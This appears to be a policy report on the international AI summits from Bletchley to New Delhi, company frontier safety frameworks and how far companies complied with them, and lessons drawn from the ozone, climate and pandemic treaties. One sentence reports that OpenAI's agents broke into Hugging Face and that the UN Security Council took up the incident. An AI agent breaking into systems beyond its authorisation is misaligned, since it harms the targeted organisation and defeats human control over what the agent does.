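| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | China |
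| Paris, February 2025 | Investment and AI in the public interest | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access and adoption | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No leading AI power |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain wanted governments to agree that the most advanced AI carried serious risks and to begin working on them together. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that harm could come from deliberate misuse or a failure to control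 the systems.

The governments promised much less than this language might suggest. They agreed to identify shared risks, develop policies that could differ by country, support scientific research and meet again in 2024.

The practical results came from outside the declaration. AI companies agreed to give government agencies early access to their models for safety tests, and Britain turned a taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to run such tests, according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a paper from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA. Governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

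China's signature was valuable in itself. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, notes that the summit series is the only international AI forum besides the UN where China considers itself a founding member. China sees bodies such as the G7 and the OECD as Western-led.

But China signed neither government text in Seoul six months later. South Korea and Britain co-chaired that summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Leaders of only ten countries and the EU agreed to the main text, as Australia's Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows. A larger group of ministers signed a separate statement the next day, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* lists them in full.

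The ministers' statement went further than anything from Bletchley in that its signatories agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. They would decide together when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists help with building biological and chemical weapons among these risks.

### What companies promised in Seoul

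Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which was held in France about nine months later.

A safety framework is a company's public plan for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight paragraphs that together describe a procedure:

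- The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider outside evaluations as well as its own.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. Outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed one.
- It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal in order to run the model.
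- It explains what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- It assigns staff and money to this work, keeps the public informed about it and explains what part outsiders play in checking it.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to give a person with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company might train the model to refuse such requests, block dangerous answers and protect the weights from theft. The company may go ahead once it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If safeguards can't reduce the risk that far, it must hold the model back.

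The company makes nearly all these judgements. It chooses the threshold, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. It may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. Some of this flexibility was sensible, because the science of testing models was new and a rigid rule could soon have been out of date, but the flexibility also let a company loosen its limits without breaking its promise.

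Competition gives each company a reason to set its threshold high, because a company with a low threshold may have to delay a profitable model while a rival with a higher one releases its own. The shared thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul would have reduced this incentive, but the texts that governments signed in Paris and New Delhi contain none.

### How well the companies complied

Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by early 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), had not published a framework by November 2025.

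The number depends on what qualifies as a framework. IBM and Samsung published documents in response to the Seoul commitments, but the independent evaluator METR (2025) left them out of its analysis of company policies. If the eight include those two, as seems likely, only six companies published nothing at all. Some companies also had very little notice. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that Britain added the later names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Short notice could excuse a newcomer for missing the deadline, but not for still having published nothing nine months later.

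The summit probably caused some companies to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and the commitments drew on them, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains in its history of British AI policy. By March 2025, ten months later, METR had nine more policies to examine. That is a quick response to a voluntary promise, although a few of these companies might have written a policy anyway as regulators took more interest. The total then seems to have stopped growing, since it was still twelve in November.

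*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

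Stelling and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The percentages also depend on how they weighted the criteria, and they measure the quality of the documents, not whether companies follow them. The figure of 54 per cent is more informative than the low median because it shows that a typical company could have tripled its score by copying what its competitors already did.

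The most serious finding is that many of the promises were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. The Seoul text was supposed to make it possible to check whether a model had crossed a threshold. Without that check, people cannot measure compliance with the most important parts of the frameworks, even though they can count how many frameworks exist.

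*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on earlier commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Nine of these companies were also among the first 16 to sign in Seoul. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, each scored at least 66 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

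The Forum publishes technical reports that help its members comply, which may partly explain the gap. But companies that signed earlier also scored higher, so the Forum's members may be the ones that took the subject most seriously from the start. Either way, signatories can differ greatly in effort, even when there are many of them.

### Paris: a larger summit and two refusals

The Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 was the companies' deadline, but France had other priorities. It planned five tracks: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety fell under trust. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes attracting investment as one of France's goals. President Emmanuel Macron's government announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

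Published counts of the signatories differ. The final list has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and the English version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) have the same list. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, while MP-IDSA gives 60 countries.

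An early list probably added to the confusion. The version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. It also includes 15 organisations, among them the company Hugging Face and a French university, but most of the 15 are not on the final list.

The United States and Britain did not sign. The American government gave no immediate explanation, according to Reuters, but MP-IDSA infers from Vice President JD Vance's speech that Washington feared excessive regulation would hold back the industry. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions about national security. MP-IDSA suggests that Britain may also have wanted to avoid annoying Washington. If the United States did fear excessive regulation and Britain did want more on governance and security, their objections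 were nearly opposite, and France could not easily have satisfied both by revising the text.

The signatories promised to widen access to AI, study its effects on jobs and energy, and support AI in the public interest. Nine of them launched a platform for public-interest AI. The signatories also reaffirmed their support for creating the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On safety, they praised the first two summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not mention catastrophic harm or record which companies had met the deadline.

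### New Delhi: ninety countries and ten uses of "voluntary"

India held the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, from 16 to 20 February 2026. India wanted to spread the benefits of AI and organised the event around seven themes, including skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. The summit brought the country a $200 billion boost, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

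The number of signatories rose after the summit closed, which explains why reports give different totals. India's IT ministry counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

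The United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed the declaration. Iran and Israel did too, which suggests that it required little of anyone. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages, and in most cases governments only "take note" of an initiative. The words "risk" and "safety" do not occur. The closest the text comes to either subject is a section on "secure and trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures by industry. They also welcome a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks.

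India obtained its own promises from companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Both global AI companies and Indian ones took part.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | New Delhi commitments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe risks from frontier models | Effects on jobs and skills; performance across languages |
| What companies publish | A safety framework | Anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems |
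| What they assess | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them | How well models work in more languages and local contexts |
| When they must hold back a model | When safeguards cannot keep its risks below a threshold | Never |

The usage data should help governments that want evidence about AI's effect on jobs and productivity, which is the purpose described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already released such data in 2025, so the promise mostly continued their existing practice, much as the Seoul commitments had done for the first three companies with frameworks.

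Testing in more languages could improve safety too, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. But a company could fulfill both New Delhi commitments and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

### Whether the wider agenda weakened the work on catastrophic risk

Over two and a half years, the focus of the summits shifted from the existential risks of frontier AI to the technology's practical effects (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The official names changed accordingly, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit and then the AI Impact Summit.

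Critics objected early to the summits' widening scope. MP-IDSA thinks Seoul's broader agenda already diluted the focus on safety, and says the Paris statement only weakly recognized it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity". Velasco and colleagues had warned a month earlier that a wider scope could draw the summits into disputes over subjects such as misinformation and social media, which other forums already handled.

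The unfinished work from Seoul supports the critics. Ministers promised shared thresholds and companies promised frameworks. The next two summits were the obvious places to review both promises, but neither summit's declaration does so. The summits are the only regular meetings at which heads of government could ask developers about a missing or inadequate framework.

American policy also contributed. In January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, President Donald Trump rescinded the previous administration's executive order on safe AI, issued just before Bletchley. Most of the leading AI companies are American. A French text that warned heavily of catastrophe would probably have met even more resistance from Washington, and it would still have been hard to reconcile with Britain's tougher objections.

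Supporters of the broader agenda can point to the number of countries involved, which more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Dennis and colleagues thought that the Paris agenda could draw emerging AI powers such as India into the talks and allow discussion of who benefits from AI. *Building Momentum*, by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and campaign groups, argues that countries will remain passive recipients unless they have real influence over data, infrastructure and local uses of AI. A country with no frontier AI company has little reason to keep sending ministers to meetings about other countries' models.

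Safety also remained part of the New Delhi programme. The Partnership ran an official session on monitoring the effects of AI agents, with speakers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the government of Singapore.

For catastrophic risk, though, which countries take part matters more than how many. The United States and China dominate AI computing power, but only two of the summits' declarations, those of Bletchley and New Delhi, have both countries' signatures. At Bletchley they accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the New Delhi declaration omits the subject.

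Their return in 2026 is also weak evidence that the new agenda persuaded them. Almost no Chinese participants attended the New Delhi summit, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), although China endorsed the declaration. The United States had a diplomatic reason to sign because, according to Fortune, its relations with India were improving after a dispute over Russian oil. The wider agenda kept the summits going and made them more representative, but there is little sign so far that it has won new support for limits on dangerous models.

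*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later, the UN Security Council, not the summit series, took up the matter.

### What has lasted

The summits' most durable results are institutions that do not depend on which country hosts the next summit. Britain and the United States set up the first national AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, and other governments followed. These institutes employ technical staff who can test models, so officials do not have to rely entirely on what companies tell them. The British and American institutes both survived a change of government, but both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

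In Seoul, governments agreed to link AI safety institutes in an international network. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry. The members have tested models jointly and held their second meeting during the Paris summit. The founders included most of the leading AI countries but not China, the second-largest AI power.

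The yearly International AI Safety Report has also continued as the summits' themes have changed. The company commitments have influenced regulation. Velasco and colleagues write that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on them. Signing the code is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's legally binding AI Act. A summit commitment can therefore become harder to ignore once a regulator adopts something similar, at least for companies that want to sell in Europe.

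### Proposals for a two-track series

In a January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting each summit in two, to preserve the work on dangerous AI without excluding most of the world. They had considered limiting the summits to safety, but thought many governments would see this as too negative.

Track 1 would deal only with the governance of the most advanced AI. Its members would be countries that met agreed criteria, such as having leading AI developers, a concentration of experts or relevant regulation. The main companies would also take part, perhaps only as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover the use of AI in the public interest. The host could choose its agenda.

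The other recommendations were meant to give the series a memory:

- A small permanent team would serve one summit after another, alongside staff whom each host appointed.
- Countries in Track 1 would bid to host and vote on the bids, two years in advance and with some rotation between regions.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, following an agenda that covered several years.
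- Ministers and technical experts would meet between the yearly summits to check progress on earlier promises.
- The series would coordinate its work with the UN and the network of safety institutes.

Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the results in a July 2026 update with the same title. Governments had named hosts up to 2028, which gives them more time to prepare. Otherwise the series still relied on informal rules, agendas that each host set and a temporary secretariat. The group again argued for a lasting secretariat, joint planning, technical meetings and two tracks, so that wider public engagement would not displace work on frontier AI.

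A permanent team is the least controversial of these ideas, and would have been useful in Paris. It could have recorded which frameworks were due, asked the companies whose frameworks were missing for an explanation, and given the results to the next host. The eight missing frameworks would then have been on an agenda, and a host would have had to decide whether to ignore them.

It would be harder to win support for the two tracks. Countries outside Track 1 would be affected by decisions they did not help make, while AI companies could attend. Hickok and colleagues objected to separate tracks for civil society, and their objection applies here too. The Oxford-led group accepts that its division between advanced AI and everything else may be artificial, but considers it justified because the most capable systems pose unusual dangers. Letting Track 2 countries comment on Track 1's plans and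 see its results would answer part of the objection, but would not settle who chooses Track 1's members.

A better structure cannot make the United States and China want limits, but it can keep a specialist discussion going while their governments are uninterested, so that those governments have work to draw on if an incident changes their minds.

### Geneva in 2027

On 12 August 2026, the Swiss government set out the broad outlines of the Geneva summit planned for June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026).

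The gap between summits has grown each time, from six months to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen. By the UN panel's estimate, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete will double two to four times between New Delhi and Geneva. That strengthens the case for the interim technical meetings, because a threshold a company set in early 2026 may need revision well before ministers next meet.

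The Geneva summit will take place only a few weeks after the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York. Governments could use it to turn any common understandings from New York into more specific commitments by the countries and companies that build frontier AI. They could also repeat what they said in New York to much the same audience.

The Partnership on AI has offered to help with the follow-up that earlier hosts neglected. It planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare advice for the Swiss, and intends to track progress on the promises governments and companies made at all four summits. The New Delhi promises should be fairly simple to track, because a company either publishes usage data or does not. With the Seoul promises, the Partnership will face the same difficulty as Stelling and colleagues unless companies rewrite their frameworks in terms that an outsider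 can check.

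## Binding treaties: ozone, climate and pandemics

Governments that want a binding treaty face a trade-off between strict terms, which may keep important states out, and weak terms, which may bring everyone in but change little. The treaties on ozone, climate and pandemics each handle this trade-off differently.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Paris Agreement (2015) | WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
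|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal duty | Cut production and use of listed chemicals | Submit a climate target and report on it | Prepare for pandemics and share supplies, with many qualifications |
| Who sets the targets | All members together | Each state for itself | No numerical targets for states |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade in the chemicals and some products | None under the treaty | None so far |
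| Help for poorer states | A fund that pays the extra cost of complying | Climate finance, which governments renegotiate regularly | A share of vaccines and other products, still under negotiation |
| Position in December 2026 | Every UN member belongs | In force, without the United States | Not yet open for signature |

### Ozone: from a framework to a phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

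In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in which they agreed to cooperate on research and share data but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol under the convention. It required members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and gave developing countries that used little of them ten extra years. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

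The Montreal Protocol's original 50 per cent cut would not have saved the ozone layer, but members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without negotiating a new treaty. Such an adjustment binds every member about six months after notification, without further ratification. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Since an amendment agreed in 1990, that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the richer ones. In practice, members have settled adjustments by consensus, but a state that holds out knows that the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

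Members used these powers quickly. In 1990 they agreed that richer countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

### Why joining became the better choice

The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had good reason to act whatever other countries did, so it did not face the prisoners' dilemma that makes states free-ride. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These estimates put a monetary value on lives saved many decades later, but much lower values would have led to the same conclusion. DuPont, the largest producer, supported an international limit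 from 1986. It faced the prospect of American regulation anyway, and it could sell the substitutes.

Poorer countries had less to gain and wanted affordable refrigerators. The protocol's trade rules mattered more to them. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and later stop importing products containing CFCs from them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

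The earlier example of ten states shows how such rules change the decision. Each state could pay $4 billion for a measure worth $1 billion to every state, so paying left it $3 billion worse off. Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members and that each broken trading relationship costs both sides $1 billion. The table leaves out the benefit of other states' payments, which a state receives whether or not it pays.

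| Other states that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12 billion | $0 |
| 3 | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| 6 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 9 | $3 billion | $9 billion |

Once more than six others have joined, a state does better by joining too, and no member then wants to leave. Getting that far is difficult because the first state to join would lose $12 billion. The Montreal Protocol reduced this danger by taking effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so an early member could not be cut off from most of the market.

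China and India were large enough to supply their own markets, so trade limits alone did not persuade them to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, only after members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The committee that runs the fund has equal numbers of seats for richer and poorer countries and has approved more than $4 billion in spending.

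### What the Montreal Protocol achieved

In 2009 the ozone treaties became the first UN treaties that every member state had ratified. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the Montreal Protocol covers. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues, continued growth in these chemicals would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

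The treaty accounts for only part of the difference between those two futures. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries had made their early cuts largely out of self-interest, pointing out that many had reduced CFC use further than the protocol then required. This fits the American cost estimates, but it explains the later cuts in developing countries less well, since those countries had less to gain and received money to make them.

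Monitoring has also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. China acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back close to their earlier level. Scientists could detect the emissions because CFCs stay in the air for decades and mix around the world, but a secret weapons laboratory or AI training run leaves no such trace.

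### Risks without cheap substitutes

CFCs were a small part of the economy, and a few chemical companies could replace them within years. Fossil fuels supply around 80 per cent of the world's energy. A group of countries that refused to import anything made with them would badly damage itself, so other states would not believe a threat to do so. Experiments have also found that linking trade to a shared goal can worsen cooperation in some conditions.

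The European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports such as steel and cement is the closest thing the climate talks have to Montreal's trade rules. The EU introduced the charge alone, without a treaty with its trading partners, and many developing countries object to it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that these countries raised the issue again at the November climate conference. Montreal's members agreed on trade limits together and then paid poorer countries to comply, which made the limits easier to accept.

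Substitutes can become cheap, however. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted in 2015, so parts of the climate problem now look more like the ozone problem. Countries are also using the Montreal Protocol itself to address part of the climate problem. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali to cut these too, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

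The Montreal design fits nuclear weapons much less well. A government that relies on them for its survival sees no substitute, and a fund cannot compensate it for giving them up. Trade limits are at least conceivable for frontier AI, because very few companies make the most advanced chips. But no safer technology yet offers the same economic and military advantages, and the states that control the chips are also racing to use them. The Montreal design probably suits narrower hazards better. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can screen orders for dangerous sequences at modest cost, and countries that require screening could refuse to buy from suppliers that do not screen.

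### Climate: binding procedures and voluntary targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for richer countries and included no trade restrictions. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target. In Paris in 2015, governments chose a design that almost every state could accept.

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each member must submit a national climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years, and each plan should go further than the last. Members must also report regularly on their emissions and progress, and experts review the reports. Every five years, governments assess their collective progress before they prepare new plans.

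Members of the Paris Agreement must take domestic measures aimed at meeting their targets, but the agreement does not require them to meet those targets. Its compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states are not entirely free to choose their targets, which must reflect their highest possible ambition. The opinion is not binding, but it may help people who sue governments in national courts.

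American politics shaped the text of the Paris Agreement. In the last hours of the talks, the United States insisted on changing a "shall" to a "should", so that the agreement would not legally oblige richer countries to adopt economy-wide targets. President Barack Obama could then join without the approval of the Senate, which would probably have refused, but a later president could leave just as easily. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), estimated that the latest departure would cancel about 0.1°C of progress in limiting warming.

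### The gap between pledges and goals

UNEP published its latest assessment on 21 October 2026. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces much of the executive summary, including these comparisons with 2025 emissions:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut if countries fully carry out their new plans | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cut needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
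| Cut needed for the smallest possible overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

The new plans would therefore deliver between a quarter and a third of the cuts that the most ambitious remaining path requires by 2035. If countries also kept the promises that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, greenhouse gas emissions that year would still be 16 billion tonnes above that path and 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

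UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), a UN information page, calls exceeding 1.5°C inevitable. On the most ambitious path, warming would probably peak at 1.7–1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether this is feasible.

Warming could reach 2.6°C this century if countries keep all their latest promises, and current policies alone would lead to 2.8°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP estimated 2.3–2.5°C for the promises, but the figures may not be fully comparable because changes in method alone had lowered that estimate by 0.1°C. The independent Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives similar figures, 2.6°C for countries' 2030 and 2035 targets and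 2.7°C for current policies. It also finds that global progress has essentially stalled for five years.

Around the time of the Paris conference, projected warming for 2100 was about 3–3.5°C, so the outlook has since improved. The agreement deserves some of the credit, but cheaper solar and wind power would have cut emissions without it. The two effects are hard to separate because climate policies helped to make solar and wind power cheaper. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

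Countries have not fully complied even with the procedural duties. New plans were due in early 2025, but only about two-thirds of countries had submitted them in time for the 2026 assessment. Submitting a plan requires little of a government, so the missing plans are a poor sign for the parts of the agreement that depend on goodwill.

### The collapse in Antalya

The yearly climate conference, COP31, opened in Antalya in November 2026, led jointly by Turkey and Australia. It ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overall agreement. Governments had last failed to adopt a deal in 2009, in Copenhagen, according to *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026).

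The organisers had proposed an "Antalya pact". It reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and aimed for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, but did not explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). Governments had accepted that need in Dubai in 2023. The EU, Britain and several countries highly vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries complained instead about the lack of progress on climate finance and on a proposed $120 billion target for helping countries adapt.

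Chatterjee and Kung, who write for an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries, blame the EU. They say many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its faults, but the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. They report that European negotiators claimed the support of 130 countries for a plan to carry out the transition, while groups with more than 100 members opposed including it. Their account relies heavily on unnamed sources, but Carbon Brief also reports that the states that refused the text were those that wanted a stronger one.

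That is unusual in consensus talks, where the least ambitious states normally decide how weak the text will be. The EU may have judged that another weak text would do more harm than an open failure. It could take that risk because no country's climate plan depended on the pact.

The conference still agreed on 36 other items, according to its organisers (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, Hürriyet Daily News). One was the transfer of an adaptation fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. The electricity target, the most concrete new goal, survived as a voluntary pledge that around 80 countries signed outside the formal talks.

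Governments could not agree on guidance about what national climate plans should contain, and postponed the subject to the next conference. This failure was less prominent but may matter more for the Paris design, because pledges will stay hard to compare without that guidance. Governments also postponed a discussion of how the climate convention takes decisions. Its members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they can't settle disagreements by majority vote, as members of the Montreal Protocol can.

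### Pandemics: an agreement that nobody can sign yet

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of talks. WHO describes it as the world's first such agreement and as legally binding, but it will not take effect until 60 states have ratified it. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained.

States that join will have to:

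- make plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, including those that begin in animals;
- strengthen their health systems and protect health workers;
- develop policies for attaching conditions to publicly funded research so that more people can get the resulting products;
- encourage companies to share technology with manufacturers in developing countries, on terms that both sides accept;
- support a supply network, which WHO will coordinate, for vaccines and other pandemic products.

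Many of these duties apply only "as appropriate" or within a country's means, so a government could comply without changing much. The agreement also states that WHO gains no power to order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination, a common fear among its opponents.

The most specific promise is that participating manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO and, in a pandemic, aim to give it rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce. They would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to need, with particular attention to developing countries. Nearly half of humanity lives in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, so even if those countries received the full 20 per cent, they would have less than an equal share unless they could buy or make more.

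In return, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. By May 2025, negotiators had not agreed on how this exchange would work, so they left it to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). States cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex.

### The bargain over pathogens

Vaccine makers need pathogen data quickly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled the design of their vaccine within two days. But by the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

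Indonesia had objected to a similar imbalance in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with a system for influenza, under which companies that use the WHO's laboratory network contribute money and promise to supply products during a pandemic. The annex would extend the idea to other pathogens.

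Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that negotiators broadly agree on what should happen after a laboratory detects a dangerous pathogen:

1. The country identifies the pathogen and assesses the risk.
2. It notifies WHO.
3. Authorised bodies make the samples and genetic sequence available.
4. Each sample and sequence carries a permanent identifier, so that others can trace its use.

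Countries do not agree on whether they would have a legal duty to report new pathogens. Many richer countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. The EU worries that a government might otherwise not report one because it posed no active risk. Many other countries want to finish a risk assessment before they report a pathogen, because scientists may find a new virus in remote wildlife where nobody is in danger.

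Countries also disagree about when the benefits should begin. Some richer countries want access to pathogens that might cause a serious international outbreak short of a pandemic, but have resisted promising medical products at that stage. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that without earlier benefits, countries like theirs could not accept a duty to share pathogens. This is a strong objection, because sharing is most useful before a pandemic starts, but countries would receive the main benefit only after WHO declares one.

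The African countries have proposed a "federated model" to give themselves more leverage. Countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and manufacturers would have to accept access conditions and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that in November 2026 Algeria, speaking for the African group, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience".

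This proposal resembles Montreal's trade rules in that companies that stayed out would lose something they need. But genetic sequences are much easier to copy than CFCs are to smuggle. If researchers post a sequence on an open database, a company can use it without signing anything. Restricting access would give companies more reason to sign contracts, but it could slow down the scientists who need the data first. Pakistan argued in November that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for lawful, traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they receive in return. That may be true of governments, but an individual laboratory may still want to publish at once.

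### A missed deadline and the UN meeting of September 2026

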